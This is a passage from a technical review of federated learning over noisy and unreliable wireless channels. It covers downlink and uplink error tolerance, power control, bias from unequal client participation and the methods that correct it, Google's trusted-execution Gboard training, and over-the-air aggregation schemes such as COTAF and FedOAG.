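The formula predicts that the uplink can tolerate 1,000 times as many errors as the downlink with five clients and a model whose range is about ten times that of the updates. In tests on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the downlink tolerated one wrong bit in 10,000 and the uplink one in ten. When clients sent whole models instead of updates, the uplink tolerated only one in 1,000. Most of the uplink's advantage therefore came from the updates being small numbers, and the rest from averaging. At an error rate of one in ten, going from one client to eight improved training with errors on the uplink but not with errors on the downlink. In the paper's equations, every client receives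 the same damaged copy of the model, so averaging cannot cancel the errors. Separate radio links would give clients different errors, and more clients might then help somewhat.

### How fast the signal must improve

Wei and Shen had already proved how the SNR should change during training, under stronger assumptions. Each client's loss must be smooth and also strongly convex, which means it curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola and so has a single minimum. The step size shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Without channel noise, the expected squared distance between the model and the optimum then falls in proportion to $1/T$.

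If clients send whole models, the noise power on both links must fall as $1/t^2$ to preserve that rate, so the SNR must grow as $t^2$. Stochastic gradients already disturb the model in every round with a power proportional to $\eta^2$, and hence to $1/t^2$, so channel noise that shrinks at least as fast does not worsen the rate. Wei and Shen call this "flying under the radar". The noise still loosens the bound by an amount proportional to the number of parameters $d$, which could matter a great deal for a large model.

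If clients send model differences, a constant SNR is enough on the uplink. The differences shrink as training converges, and at constant SNR the noise shrinks with them. The paper's theorem still requires the downlink noise to fall as $1/t^2$, although the abstract gives the impression that a constant SNR is enough in both directions. The server has to send the whole model because a newly selected client does not have the previous model to add a difference to.

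Upadhyay and Hashemi allow downlink noise to fall more slowly, with power proportional to $1/t$. This is consistent with the result above because they aim for a slower convergence rate, $1/\sqrt{T}$, and measure the gradient instead of the distance to the optimum. Both results give sufficient conditions, so training may also work with more noise than they permit.

### Power control and receive diversity

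The SNR can grow without using more energy overall. Wei and Shen divide a fixed budget $P$ over $T$ rounds as

$$P_t = \frac{6Pt^2}{T(T+1)(2T+1)}$$

In a 500-round run, the last round gets three times the average power, and the first 50 rounds together get 0.1% of the energy. This rule sets only the average power in each round, so a faster control loop has to compensate for fading, the moment-to-moment changes in how much of the signal gets through. One method is channel inversion, in which a device transmits more strongly when its channel is weak.

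Receive diversity is an alternative when the transmitter cannot change its power. The receiver averages several copies of the signal, obtained through multiple antennas or repeated transmissions. If the copies have independent noise, averaging $k$ of them divides the noise power by $k$. Because $k$ must be a whole number, the SNR rises in steps.

Wei and Shen tested power control on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and next-character prediction on Shakespeare's plays. The server picked 20 of 2,000 clients per round for MNIST, 10 of 100 for CIFAR-10 and 10 of 300 for Shakespeare. Equal power gave an SNR of 10 dB in every round. In the runs with differences, rising power applied only to the downlink, and the uplink stayed at 10 dB. These are the final test accuracies:

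| Task and data split | No noise | Whole models, equal power | Whole models, rising power | Differences, equal power | Differences, rising downlink power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random | 99.3% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, uneven | 99.1% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 79.5% | 71.7% | 78.9% | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 54.3% | 44.3% | 52.1% | 47.7% | 53.2% |
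| Shakespeare, random | 57.8% | 52.9% | 57.8% | 53.3% | 57.8% |
| Shakespeare, by role | 56.8% | 54.4% | 56.4% | 54.3% | 56.2% |

The last two columns are the most informative because only the downlink changed between them. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, a better-timed downlink recovered 5.5 of the 6.6 points lost to noise, although the uplink stayed at 10 dB throughout. The theorem assumes convexity, but the pattern also held for these non-convex networks. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with all ten clients participating in every round, raising the power in proportion to $t$ or $\log t$ helped much less than raising it in proportion to $t^2$. With equal power and uneven data, accuracy declined after about round 350.

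If the average SNR is 10 dB, then under the formula the noise is stronger than the signal until about round 90 of 500. It is therefore puzzling that Wei and Shen report very similar performance for all the methods in the early rounds. They attribute this to stochastic gradient noise, which dominates at that stage.

The evidence for receive diversity is weaker. On CIFAR-10, using between 1 and 25 copies gave 75.6% accuracy on random data and 47.8% on uneven data, which the paper describes as 3.9 and 3.4 points better than equal power. Those gains match a comparison with the equal-power results for whole models, but according to the figure caption, clients sent differences. Compared with the equal-power results for differences, the gains would be 1.7 and 0.1 points. The energy comparison is also unclear. The schedule averages about 18 copies per round, and the paper states that both the transmit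 power and the total energy stayed the same, which is impossible with repeated transmissions.

### Training that allows for noise

Instead of improving the signal, Ang and colleagues change what clients minimise. For random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ per parameter, their clients add a penalty, or regulariser, to the loss:

$$F_i(w) + \sigma^2\|\nabla F_i(w)\|^2$$

The penalty is meant to steer clients toward flat regions of the loss, because where the loss is steep, a small error in the model changes it a lot. The paper derives the penalty by approximating the loss near $w$ with a linear function.

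The derived penalty does not distinguish sharp minima of $F_i$ from flat ones, because the gradient is zero at both and so the penalty is zero. Averaging the loss over small random errors gives a different extra term, $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}$ times the sum of the curvatures along all the parameters, which does distinguish them. The paper also miscalculates the gradient of the penalty as $\sigma^2\,\nabla F_i(w)$. The correct gradient is $2\sigma^2\,\nabla^2F_i(w)\,\nabla F_i(w)$, where $\nabla^2F_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The paper's formula only makes each training step $1+\sigma^2$ times as long. If the simulations used it, the method was ordinary training with the step size doubled, since $\sigma^2$ was 1.

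For errors of limited length but unknown direction, the same paper poses a worst-case problem:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le r}\ F_i(w+\epsilon)$$

Finding the worst error $\epsilon$ is hard, so in each round the client draws a random error of length $r$ and computes the gradient at the model with that error added. It adds this gradient to a running average of earlier ones to limit the influence of any single draw. It then minimises an approximate loss built from the current draw and that average, with a penalty for moving far from the current model, and moves the model part of the way to the result.

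Random errors are typically much less harmful than the worst one, however. With 784 pixels per image, as in the simulations, only about 1/28 of a random error's length typically lies along the most harmful direction. The method therefore protects against typical errors of length $r$, with no guarantee for the worst one. It converges at a rate of $1/t^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1. This is slower than the $1/t$ rate of noise-free training, although the paper calls it faster.

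In simulations, both methods were more accurate than ordinary federated training with the same noise. The task, telling odd digits from even ones with a linear classifier, was easy, and all the clients' data came from the same distribution. Given the error in the gradient, a fair test of the regulariser would compare it with ordinary training at several step sizes.

*Noise-Robust and Resource-Efficient ADMM-based Federated Learning* (Lari, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) modifies the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). In ADMM, each client keeps its own model, with a penalty for differing from the server's model. It also stores a dual variable, a list of numbers that accumulates past differences between the two models. The client uses the model it receives from the server to update both the dual variable and its own model, so noise in the received model enters twice.

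Lari and colleagues' algorithm, RERCE-Fed, removes the dual variable, so the client only needs the combination $2w_t - w_{t-1}$ of the server's last two models. If the client computed this from two noisy copies, the noise power would be $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$ times that of one copy. The server therefore computes the combination and sends the result, which picks up noise only once. This fivefold reduction in noise power is 7 dB, the same as the improvement they measured when all 100 clients took part.

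With that change alone, errors accumulated when the server picked only some of the clients, and training failed to converge even with 90 of 100 clients per round. In RERCE-Fed, unselected clients keep their latest models and the server averages only the models it has just received. This version converged with as few as four clients per round, and selecting more than ten brought little benefit. Letting unselected clients continue to train on the last model they received reduced the error substantially, with no extra communication.

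The task was least-squares regression on artificial data with 128 parameters, for which each client can calculate its best response exactly, unlike with neural networks. The loss was quadratic, so the experiment did not include the lasting shift that downlink noise can cause when curvature varies. Both noise levels were fairly low, with SNRs of about 32 and 20 dB, compared with 10 dB in Wei and Shen's experiments. *Unified Robust and Convergent Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Channel Noise and Heterogeneity* (2025) reports only a slight loss of accuracy at $-10$ dB, where the noise is ten times as strong as the signal, with devices transmitting simultaneously. These figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because an SNR can refer to a whole model, a difference or the combined signal of many clients.

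### Where real channels break the assumptions

The assumption of a convex loss fails most obviously, since neural networks have non-convex losses. It is also becoming less necessary. *Over-the-Air Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Mobile Wireless Networks* (2026) proves convergence without it, and its bound has a separate term for receiver noise. *Improving Wireless Federated Learning via Joint Downlink-Uplink Beamforming over Analog Transmission* (2025), which designs the downlink and uplink together, still assumes strong convexity.

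The assumption that noise is zero-mean is a more serious problem. To recover an analogue value, the transmitter or receiver has to know how much the channel weakened the signal. If the true factor is 1 and the receiver estimates 0.9, every value comes out 11% too large. This is equivalent to a slightly larger step if the values are the difference between two models, but if they are a whole model, it scales up every parameter, which can change the model's predictions. The error depends on the signal and affects many parameters in the same way, so it is neither zero-mean nor independent. *Rethinking Federated Learning Over the Air* (2025) calls such estimation errors inevitable in practice. *Robust Segmented Analog Broadcast Design to Accelerate Wireless Federated Learning* (2025) drops the zero-mean assumption for them, designs the downlink for any estimation error up to a set fraction of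 the channel's strength, and tests the design on simulated cellular channels.

Bit errors are not zero-mean either, although Qu and colleagues treat them that way. If a system stores values as evenly spaced levels in plain binary, flipping a tenth of the bits moves each value, on average, a fifth of the way towards the middle of the range. For updates centred on zero, this bias only shortens the step, which may help explain why the uplink tolerated so many errors.

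Channel noise may also not be independent across clients, since a nearby transmitter can interfere with many phones at once. The effective-noise model can include such interference, but dividing by $n$ in the bounds is then no longer valid.

Experiments on real radios could show how much these violations matter, but they are rare. Wei and Shen, Upadhyay and Hashemi, Ang and colleagues, and Lari and colleagues all simulated the noise in their experiments. In *Beyond Assumptions*, Hayek, Murthy and colleagues (2025) built a real 5G network with six Raspberry Pi computers as clients and a software-defined radio as the base station. They trained an image classifier on it and compared 5G with WiFi and Ethernet. The links were digital, so the experiment measured delay and not the effect of perturbed values.

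The uplink was the bottleneck on that network. Hayek and colleagues measured an upload speed of 22.9 megabits per second and a download speed of 79.8 on a 40 MHz channel, with more time allotted to downloads, as is usual. At those speeds, a device with the link to itself needs about one second to upload the 2.9-megabyte model and 0.3 seconds to download it. An operator who switched from digital to analogue transmission to relieve the uplink would have to protect the downlink from noise or keep it digital.

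## What is lost when updates arrive late or not at all?

On a digital link, most radio noise delays updates, and an update that arrives after the deadline adds nothing to its round. The damage depends more on which clients' updates are missing than on how many are missing.

Updates that go missing at random only make the average noisier. Losing half of them raises the random error by 41%, so training needs roughly twice as many rounds to average out the noise but reaches the same result. The harm lasts only if some clients' updates arrive less often than others' and those clients' data also differ from the rest.

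### Training for the wrong objective

Wang and Ji (2023), in *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging*, worked out what FedAvg minimises in that case. Suppose client $i$ takes part in each round with probability $q_i$, independently of other rounds and clients. If the server adds up the updates that arrive and divides by the total number of clients, training minimises

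$$\tilde F(w) = \frac{\sum_i q_i F_i(w)}{\sum_i q_i}$$

instead of the plain average of the losses $F_i$. Researchers call this objective inconsistency.

If two clients have losses $x^2$ and $(x-10)^2$ and take part with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, FedAvg settles at 1 instead of the fair optimum of 5. The slopes of the losses are $2x$ and $2(x-10)$, which cancel at 5 when weighted equally. FedAvg weights them by 0.9 and 0.1, which gives $1.8x + 0.2(x-10) = 2x - 2$. This is zero at 1, so more rounds or smaller steps do not help. The second client's loss there is 81, compared with 25 at the fair optimum.

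The problem is also hard to notice if the operator measures the loss only on clients that take part. That average is 9 at the biased solution and 25 at the fair one, so the biased model looks better. The true average over both clients is 41 for the biased model and 25 for the fair one.

Dividing by the number of updates that arrived, as FedAvg usually does, changes the weights again. In the example, only the first client takes part in 81% of rounds, only the second in 1%, both in 9%, and neither in the remaining 9%. A client gets full weight when it is alone and half when both take part. Over the rounds with at least one update, the second client's average weight is therefore $(0.01 + 0.045)/0.91$, or 6%, and the model settles at 0.6. *Empowering Federated Learning with Implicit Gossiping* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024) derives a general formula for losses of this shape that gives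 the same result.

Charging habits, network coverage and radio fading can make participation unequal, and the server's own rules can make it more so. Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*, note that selecting extra devices and keeping only the fastest replies introduces a selection bias.

Participation can also vary over time while remaining equally likely for every client. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 clients learning to read house numbers (the SVHN dataset), all with the same probability of taking part, which rose and fell in a sine wave. FedAvg's accuracy dropped by over 10% when the wave became stronger. The paper attributes this to bias, but clients with equal probabilities have equal expected weight. Under the paper's formula, strengthening the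 wave also cuts average participation from 9% to 5%, so fewer clients took part per round and their number varied more between rounds. That could explain the drop without any change in the objective.

### Giving rare clients more weight

The direct correction is to multiply each update by $1/q_i$. In the example, the second client's update, which arrives in one round in ten, then counts ten times as much, and the model settles around 5. This increases variance, because the model makes a large jump whenever a client that rarely responds sends an update. The server also has to know $q_i$, which it usually doesn't.

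Wang and Ji's algorithm, FedAU, estimates the weight during training. Each client counts the rounds between its appearances, keeps a running average of these intervals, and multiplies its update by that average before uploading it. For a client that takes part in one round in ten, the average is about ten, which is $1/q_i$. The algorithm stores only three numbers per client. It also works with secure aggregation, which uses cryptography so that the server sees only the sum of the updates.

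Early in training, one long gap between a client's updates could give it a very large weight. FedAU therefore stops counting at $K$ rounds, records $K$ as the interval and starts again. This lowers the variance but brings back some of the bias. If a client takes part in each round with probability $q_i$, its expected influence becomes $1-(1-q_i)^K$ of its fair share. With $K = 50$, that is 64% for a client that takes part in 2% of rounds, but 5% for one that takes part in 0.1%.

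For smooth losses that need not be convex, Wang and Ji proved that the average squared gradient is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{Q}{nT}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{V}{E}} + \zeta\right) + \frac{\log^2 T}{T}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the stochastic gradients and $\zeta$ measures how much the clients' gradients differ. With the right weights, $Q$ is about the average of $1/q_i$, which is 5.6 in the two-client example. The last term arises because the probabilities are unknown, and it shrinks faster than the others. The proof assumes that clients participate independently, and that either the gradient is bounded or the weights are already close to correct.

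### Remembering the last update

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Federated Learning in the Presence of Arbitrary Device Unavailability*, replace missing updates with old ones. In their algorithm, MIFA (memory-augmented impatient federated averaging), the server stores the latest update from every client. In each round it sends the model to the available clients, overwrites the stored updates of those that reply, and moves the model by the average of all $n$ stored updates. Every client has weight $1/n$ in every round, so the two-client example settles at 5 without anyone having to estimate a probability.

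The storage grows with $n \times d$. Google's early next-word predictor, with 1.4 million parameters and 1.5 million users, would need about 8 terabytes at four bytes per number. Alternatively, each client can store its own last update and send only the change, while the server keeps a running average. *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (2025), a review, warns that very constrained devices may not have room for the stored update.

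For strongly convex losses, the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks as

$$\frac{(\bar\tau + 1)\,V}{nET}$$

plus terms of order $1/T^2$ if the longest absence stays bounded. Here $\bar\tau$ is the average number of rounds since the server last received an update from a client. Gu and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for the leading term. Unlike in FedAU's bound, differences between clients' data appear only in the faster-fading terms, because every client is represented in every round. For non-convex losses the rate is $\sqrt{(\bar\nu+1)/(nET)}$, where $\bar\nu$ is the average over clients of their longest permitted absence. That proof needs a fixed limit on each client's absence, which random participation does not satisfy. Both proofs require every client to reply in the first round.

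Gu and colleagues compared MIFA with a version of FedAvg that picks a random set of clients and waits for all of them. If $q_i$ is the probability that client $i$ is available in a round, the time this version of FedAvg needs depends on $1/q_i$ for the least available client, while MIFA's depends on the average of $1/q_i$ across clients. If 99 clients are always available and one is available in 1% of rounds, the value is 100 for FedAvg and about 2 for MIFA. But Google's 2019 system avoided such waits by discarding stragglers, so the comparison does not show how much time MIFA would save there.

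Wang and Ji compared both approaches on 250 simulated clients with very uneven data. How often a client took part depended on which kinds of image it held. These are the test accuracies on two collections of small photographs, with FedAU's cutoff at 50 rounds:

| Method | CIFAR-10, random participation | CINIC-10, random participation | CIFAR-10, cyclic participation | CINIC-10, cyclic participation |
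|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the clients taking part | 74.1% | 56.6% | 73.3% | 55.0% |
| Weights from the true probabilities | 77.0% | 60.5% | 76.1% | 59.8% |
| FedAU | 77.3% | 62.7% | 76.6% | 60.9% |
| MIFA, with 250 times the memory | 77.5% | 61.5% | 70.6% | 50.2% |

MIFA did about as well as FedAU when clients came and went at random, but worse than plain averaging when clients followed a cycle with long absences. An update computed hundreds of rounds ago can point in the wrong direction for the current model, and MIFA reapplies it every round until the client returns.

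It seems odd that FedAU did better than weights based on the true probabilities. Wang and Ji explain that a client with a 2% chance of taking part in each round does so about 200 times in 10,000 rounds, give or take 14, and FedAU's weights follow the actual count. The cutoff also helped, even though it left the rarest clients with only 64% of their fair influence, evidently because the reduction in variance outweighed the bias it caused.

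### Clients that finish only part of the work

A straggler may send partial work before the deadline, such as the result of one local step instead of nine. Using this partial work also distorts the objective, even if every client replies in every round. In the two-client example, suppose the first client always completes nine small steps and the second only one. Where the two clients' slopes are equally steep, the first client's update is about nine times as long as the second's, so training again settles near 1.

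To correct the weights, the FedNova server divides each client's contribution by its number of local steps, as Xiang and colleagues (2024) describe it. Dividing the first client's update by nine brings the example back to about 5. The server needs to know how many steps each client took, and the method assumes that every client takes part, so it does not correct for clients that send no update.

FedProx changes the local training instead. Each client minimises

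$$F_i(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w - w_t\|^2$$

where $w_t$ is the model it received. The penalty pulls the client back towards the shared model, so extra local steps carry it less far and the difference between fast and slow clients shrinks. It does not disappear, and a large $\lambda$ also slows useful progress.

### Training without rounds

Asynchronous training removes the deadline. A client downloads the current model, trains, and uploads its update whenever it finishes. By then the server may have changed the model several times, so the update is stale because it was computed from an older version. If the server applies each update alone, it can't use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates by revealing only their sum.

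FedBuff, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, collects client updates in a buffer. Once the buffer holds $b$ updates, the server averages them, changes the model and empties the buffer. The server multiplies each update by $1/\sqrt{1+\tau}$, where the staleness $\tau$ is the number of model changes between the client's download and the use of its update, so an update that is three versions old gets half weight. A larger buffer means fewer model changes, so if the staleness is at most $\tau_{\max}$ without a buffer, it is at most $\lceil \tau_{\max}/b \rceil$ with one.

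The bound on the average squared gradient is of the order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{ET}} + \frac{E\,(1+\tau_{\max}^2)}{b^2\,T}$$

where $T$ counts model changes. Staleness affects only the second term, which fades faster. The proof assumes that gradients and staleness are both bounded, and it analyses the method without the down-weighting.

Nguyen and colleagues counted how many client trips each method needed to reach a target accuracy. One trip is a download, a pass over the client's data and an upload. They kept 1,000 clients training at a time and used a buffer of ten. The tasks were recognising attributes of celebrity faces (CelebA, 9,343 clients), judging the sentiment of tweets (Sent140, 660,120 clients) and CIFAR-10 (5,000 clients). The figures are in thousands of trips:

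| Method | CelebA, to 90% | Sent140, to 69% | CIFAR-10, to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedBuff | 31.9 | 124.7 | 67.5 |
| Asynchronous, no buffer (FedAsync) | 37.1 | 308.9 | 73.3 |
| FedAvg with server momentum | 104 | 216 | 122.7 |
| FedAvg | 231 | over 600 | 386.7 |
| FedProx | 228 | over 600 | 292.7 |

Most of FedBuff's advantage in trips probably comes from changing the model after every ten updates, whereas the synchronous methods waited for 1,000. With only ten clients at a time, FedBuff performed similarly to FedAvg with momentum, in which the server carries part of its previous step into the next one. But synchronous training with so few clients would take much longer by the clock, so asynchrony is still useful for training many clients in parallel.

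The experiment did not test objective inconsistency, because clients arrived at a constant rate and their delays did not depend on their data. If the server picks each new client at random from a large population, slow phones start as often as fast ones, and FedBuff eventually uses their work instead of discarding it. But the down-weighting reduces their influence. If both clients in the running example take part equally often, but the second one's updates are always eight versions old, those updates count a third as much and training settles at 2.5. In a small group where every client starts again as soon as it finishes, fast clients also contribute more often.

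Meta has put asynchronous federated learning into production. *Papaya* (2021), which describes its system, reports that asynchronous training was faster, handled stragglers better and produced better models than synchronous training. According to *Green Federated Learning* (2023), the system uses FedBuff for asynchronous training and selects a new device as soon as one responds.

### Postponing the broadcast

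Xiang and colleagues' 2024 method, FedPBC (federated postponed broadcast), changes when the server sends out the model. It is meant for clients that can always compute but whose uplinks sometimes fail. In each round:

1. Every client trains its own local model, whether or not its link works.
2. Clients with working links upload their models, and the server averages them.
3. The server sends the average back to those clients only. The others keep their own models and continue from there.

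In effect, the connected clients average their models with each other through the server. The paper calls this implicit gossiping because it resembles gossip algorithms, in which computers repeatedly average their values with whichever neighbours they can reach until the values match.

The bias disappears because replacing several models by their mean leaves their sum unchanged. If $\bar w_t$ is the average of all $n$ local models, connected or not, then

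$$\bar w_{t+1} = \bar w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_t^i$$

Every client contributes equally in every round, and a client cut off for ten rounds returns with ten rounds of training in its model. In the two-client example, the average settles at 5. Between averaging steps, each client's copy of the model drifts towards 0 or 10, and a smaller step size reduces this drift.

Under FedPBC, the average squared gradient falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds if every link works with probability at least $c$ in every round. The probabilities can be unknown and can change arbitrarily above $c$. However, the bound has a very loose constant, with one error term carrying a factor of about 160,000 for $c = 0.1$ and 100 clients, so the support for FedPBC is mainly experimental. With 100 clients and link probabilities that changed over time, FedPBC reached 84.0% accuracy on SVHN, compared with 72.7%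 for FedAvg, 80.3% for FedAU and 79.2% for MIFA. On CIFAR-10, FedPBC reached 65.0% and FedAvg 56.2%, but MIFA was slightly ahead at 65.5%. FedPBC can use work that clients do while disconnected, which helps when only the link fails but not when a phone is switched off.

The 2026 paper by Xiang and colleagues extends the idea to clients that do no work while away. In its new algorithm, FedSWE, a returning client multiplies its update by the number of rounds since it last took part. FedAU is similar but uses the average interval instead of the latest one.

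Gossip fails if two groups of clients are never online together, as can happen across time zones. Suppose the client with loss $x^2$ appears only in even rounds and the other only in odd ones. They never average with each other, so the server's model ends up alternating between 0 and 10. Xiang and colleagues proved that postponed broadcast alone cannot fix this. FedSWE therefore includes the server's previous model in each average, as if it came from $k$ extra clients. The previous model carries information from one group to the other. Setting $k$ near $n$ worked best. Much larger values slowed training because the model barely moves.

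FedSWE's measured gains are smaller than FedPBC's. On CIFAR-10, when client participation followed a sine wave, FedSWE reached 64.2%, FedAvg 62.1% and FedAU 63.0%, with standard deviations of about two points. MIFA reached 65.5% and weighting by the true probabilities reached 67.3%, but FedSWE needs neither MIFA's memory nor known probabilities.

### Google's system: upload once, train later

These corrections work best when clients return often, which phones in a large network rarely do. Daly and colleagues describe a Japanese Gboard model that Google trained in the old way, using 6,500 phones in each of 3,000 rounds over 38 days. The 8.5 million phones that took part made 19.5 million contributions, or about 2.3 each. FedAU cannot estimate much from two appearances, and MIFA's stored updates could be weeks old. Wang and Ji cite a proof that if each client takes part only once, no algorithm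 can reach the fair optimum without extra information.

The system that Daly and colleagues announced on 2 October 2026 avoids the problem by no longer training on phones. It relies on trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a server's processor that keep data hidden from the operator and can prove which program they are running. The process has two stages:

1. A phone prepares its training examples. It checks that a public log lists both the software that manages the decryption keys and the programs allowed to use the data. It then encrypts the examples and uploads them once.
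2. When enough uploads have arrived, the training program starts on the server. The key service releases keys only to the listed programs. The program decides which uploads to use in each round, computes the gradients and releases models with noise added for privacy.

The system stores examples from every client, rather than updates as MIFA does. It can compute a gradient at the current model whenever it needs one, so the gradients are never stale, and phones can disconnect after uploading without disturbing any round.

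In the old system, only 24% of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point contributed to the Japanese model. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Among the phones that uploaded, there was no bias towards those available more often.

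Google also tested an English model on live Gboard users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. Training took three weeks, compared with two months for the previous production model. The privacy budget, which limits how much the released models can reveal about any one person, was 0.215 instead of 0.641 (smaller is more private). Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. The results do not show whether the model improved for people whose phones had rarely taken part before.

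Some data are still missing because a phone must be charging and on WiFi to upload. The equal treatment therefore covers only the phones that uploaded, not all users. Most available phones that did not upload had no eligible data. Uploads that arrive after training starts cannot join that run. Waiting longer for them leaves less time to train because the keys expire. With a 30-day limit, six days of collection leave 24 for training. Failures also shift to the server, where the program saves encrypted recovery data so that it can resume after a crash. The trusted hardware also has known security weaknesses.

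The design does not correct bad data either. Because the server computes the gradients, a hijacked phone can no longer send an arbitrary gradient, but it can still upload false examples. Errors from wrong labels and faulty phone software enter the data before encryption, and the operator cannot inspect the uploads to find them.

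## What changes when devices transmit at the same time?

The methods so far assume that the server receives each client's update separately. On a radio link, each client then needs its own time slot or frequency, so rounds take longer as clients join. Uploads on the Raspberry Pi 5G network took about one second per device, so 30 devices taking turns would need about half a minute per round. Over-the-air aggregation avoids this delay by having all clients transmit at once as analogue signals, so that their radio waves add up at the server's antenna. Plain averaging needs only the sum, so the server does not have to know which client sent which update.

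All clients send their first parameter at the same instant, then their second, and so on. A round therefore takes as many transmissions as the model has parameters, regardless of how many clients take part.

### From radio waves to an average

If client $i$ transmits the signal $x_i$, the server receives

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i x_i + z$$

The channel coefficient $h_i$ is a complex number. Its size $|h_i|$ is the fraction of the signal's amplitude that reaches the receiver, and its angle gives the phase, the point in the wave's cycle at which it arrives. The receiver noise $z$ has variance $\sigma^2$ per parameter.

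If clients sent their updates unchanged, a client with a good channel would count for more than one with a bad channel. With channel inversion, each client cancels its own channel in advance by sending $x_i = \gamma\Delta_i/h_i$, where the scale $\gamma$ is the same for everyone. The server divides what it receives by $\gamma n$:

$$\frac{y}{\gamma n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i + \frac{z}{\gamma n}$$

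The noise enters once, after the addition but before the division by $n$. Its power in the average is $d\sigma^2/(\gamma^2n^2)$, so doubling the number of clients cuts it to a quarter. If each client sent its update in a separate analogue transmission, every update would pick up its own noise, and doubling the number of clients would only halve the noise power.

### The weakest channel sets the scale

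A transmitter has limited power, so $\|x_i\|^2 \le P$. Channel inversion then requires

$$\gamma \le \frac{\sqrt{P}\,|h_i|}{\|\Delta_i\|}$$

for every client. If the updates are equally long, the client with the weakest channel determines $\gamma$, and everyone else has to transmit more quietly than they could. Suppose the weakest amplitude is 0.1 instead of 1. The scale $\gamma$ falls to a tenth and the noise power in the average rises 100-fold, even if all the other channels are perfect.

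The usual way out is truncation. Clients whose channel is below a threshold $\phi$ stay silent, so the scale only has to suit channels of strength $\phi$ or better. How often a client takes part then depends on its location. Under Rayleigh fading, a standard model for signals that arrive by many reflected paths, the probability that a client exceeds the threshold is

$$p = e^{-\phi^2/\Lambda}$$

where $\Lambda$ is the average of $|h_i|^2$. With $\phi = 1$, a client with $\Lambda = 2$ takes part in 61% of rounds and one with $\Lambda = 0.5$ in only 14%. This is the objective inconsistency of the previous section, now caused by the power control itself. If the two clients with losses $x^2$ and $(x-10)^2$ had these gains, and the server always divided by two, training would settle at 1.8 instead of 5.

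Lowering the threshold to 0.1 almost removes the bias, because the two clients then take part in 99.5% and 98% of rounds. But it also makes $\gamma$ ten times smaller. In a large population split equally between the two kinds of client, the noise power in the average would rise about 14-fold, even though the server would receive updates from 2.7 times as many clients per round.

### COTAF: turning up the volume as updates shrink

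Sery, Shlezinger and colleagues (2020), in *Over-the-Air Federated Learning from Heterogeneous Data*, dealt with the noise first. Their algorithm, COTAF (convergent over-the-air federated learning), relies on the fact that updates get shorter as training converges. Sent at a fixed amplification, they would eventually disappear in the noise. COTAF works as follows on channels without fading:

1. Each client takes $E$ local steps and computes its update $\Delta_t^i$.
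2. It multiplies the update by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, where $\alpha_t = P / \max_i \mathbb{E}\|\Delta_t^i\|^2$. This scaling before transmission is a simple form of precoding. The client with the longest expected update uses its full power.
3. All clients transmit, and the server divides the received sum by $n\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and adds the result to the model.

The noise power that reaches the model is

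$$\frac{d\sigma^2}{n^2\alpha_t} = \frac{d\sigma^2}{n^2P}\,\max_i\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_t^i\|^2$$

so it falls along with the updates. This holds the SNR constant, which is enough on the uplink when clients send differences. For smooth, strongly convex losses, Sery and colleagues proved that the gap to the lowest loss shrinks as $1/T$, the same rate as without noise.

The expected length of the updates isn't known in advance, so in their experiments Sery and colleagues estimated it by first simulating noise-free training on a fifth of the data. A theoretical upper bound on the gradients would also work, but a loose bound wastes power.

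When channels fade, COTAF uses truncation, so only clients whose channels exceed a threshold transmit. Its theorem for this case assumes that every set of $K$ clients is equally likely to exceed the threshold, which rules out the bias caused by unequal channels. Sery and colleagues suggest enforcing the assumption by giving priority to the clients with the strongest channels. This keeps the number of participants at $K$, but a client near the server would still participate more often than a distant one.

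In the first of two simulated tasks, 50 clients learned to predict a song's release year from 90 audio features, at SNRs of $-6$ and 6 dB. COTAF came close to noise-free training, and with 200 clients its performance was practically the same. In the second task, ten clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 at $-4$ dB and reached about 70% accuracy, which matches training on pooled data. COTAF also did better than noise-free FedAvg on this task. Sery and colleagues attribute this to mild noise, which can reduce overfitting and help training escape poor local minima.

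An SNR of $-4$ dB adds little noise if it refers to the power per parameter, because dividing by the number of clients, ten, leaves noise with only 2.5% of the power of one client's update. But the paper's formulas limit the power of the whole update. Taken literally, they would give the noise 2,500 times the power of an update for a network with 100,000 parameters, and training could hardly have worked.

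### FedOAG: silent clients without the bias

FedOAG, which *Over-the-Air Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Mobile Wireless Networks* introduced in September 2026, keeps truncation and corrects its bias. It adapts the postponed broadcast of FedPBC to summed signals. In each round:

1. Every client trains its own local model for $E$ steps, whether or not it can transmit.
2. Clients with $|h_i| \ge \gamma/\sqrt{P}$ become active. Each computes $\Delta_i$, all the progress it has made since its last successful transmission, divided by the step size.
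3. The active clients report the length of $\Delta_i$ to the server over an ordinary digital link. The server returns the largest of these lengths, $B_t$.
4. Each active client sends $\gamma\Delta_i/(h_iB_t)$. This gradient normalisation keeps every client within its power limit, because $\Delta_i/B_t$ is never longer than 1.
5. The server rescales the sum by $B_t/\gamma$ and divides by the number of active clients. It multiplies the result by the step size and adds the average of the models from which those clients started, which it has kept in storage.
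6. The server sends the new model back to the active clients only. The others continue from their own models.

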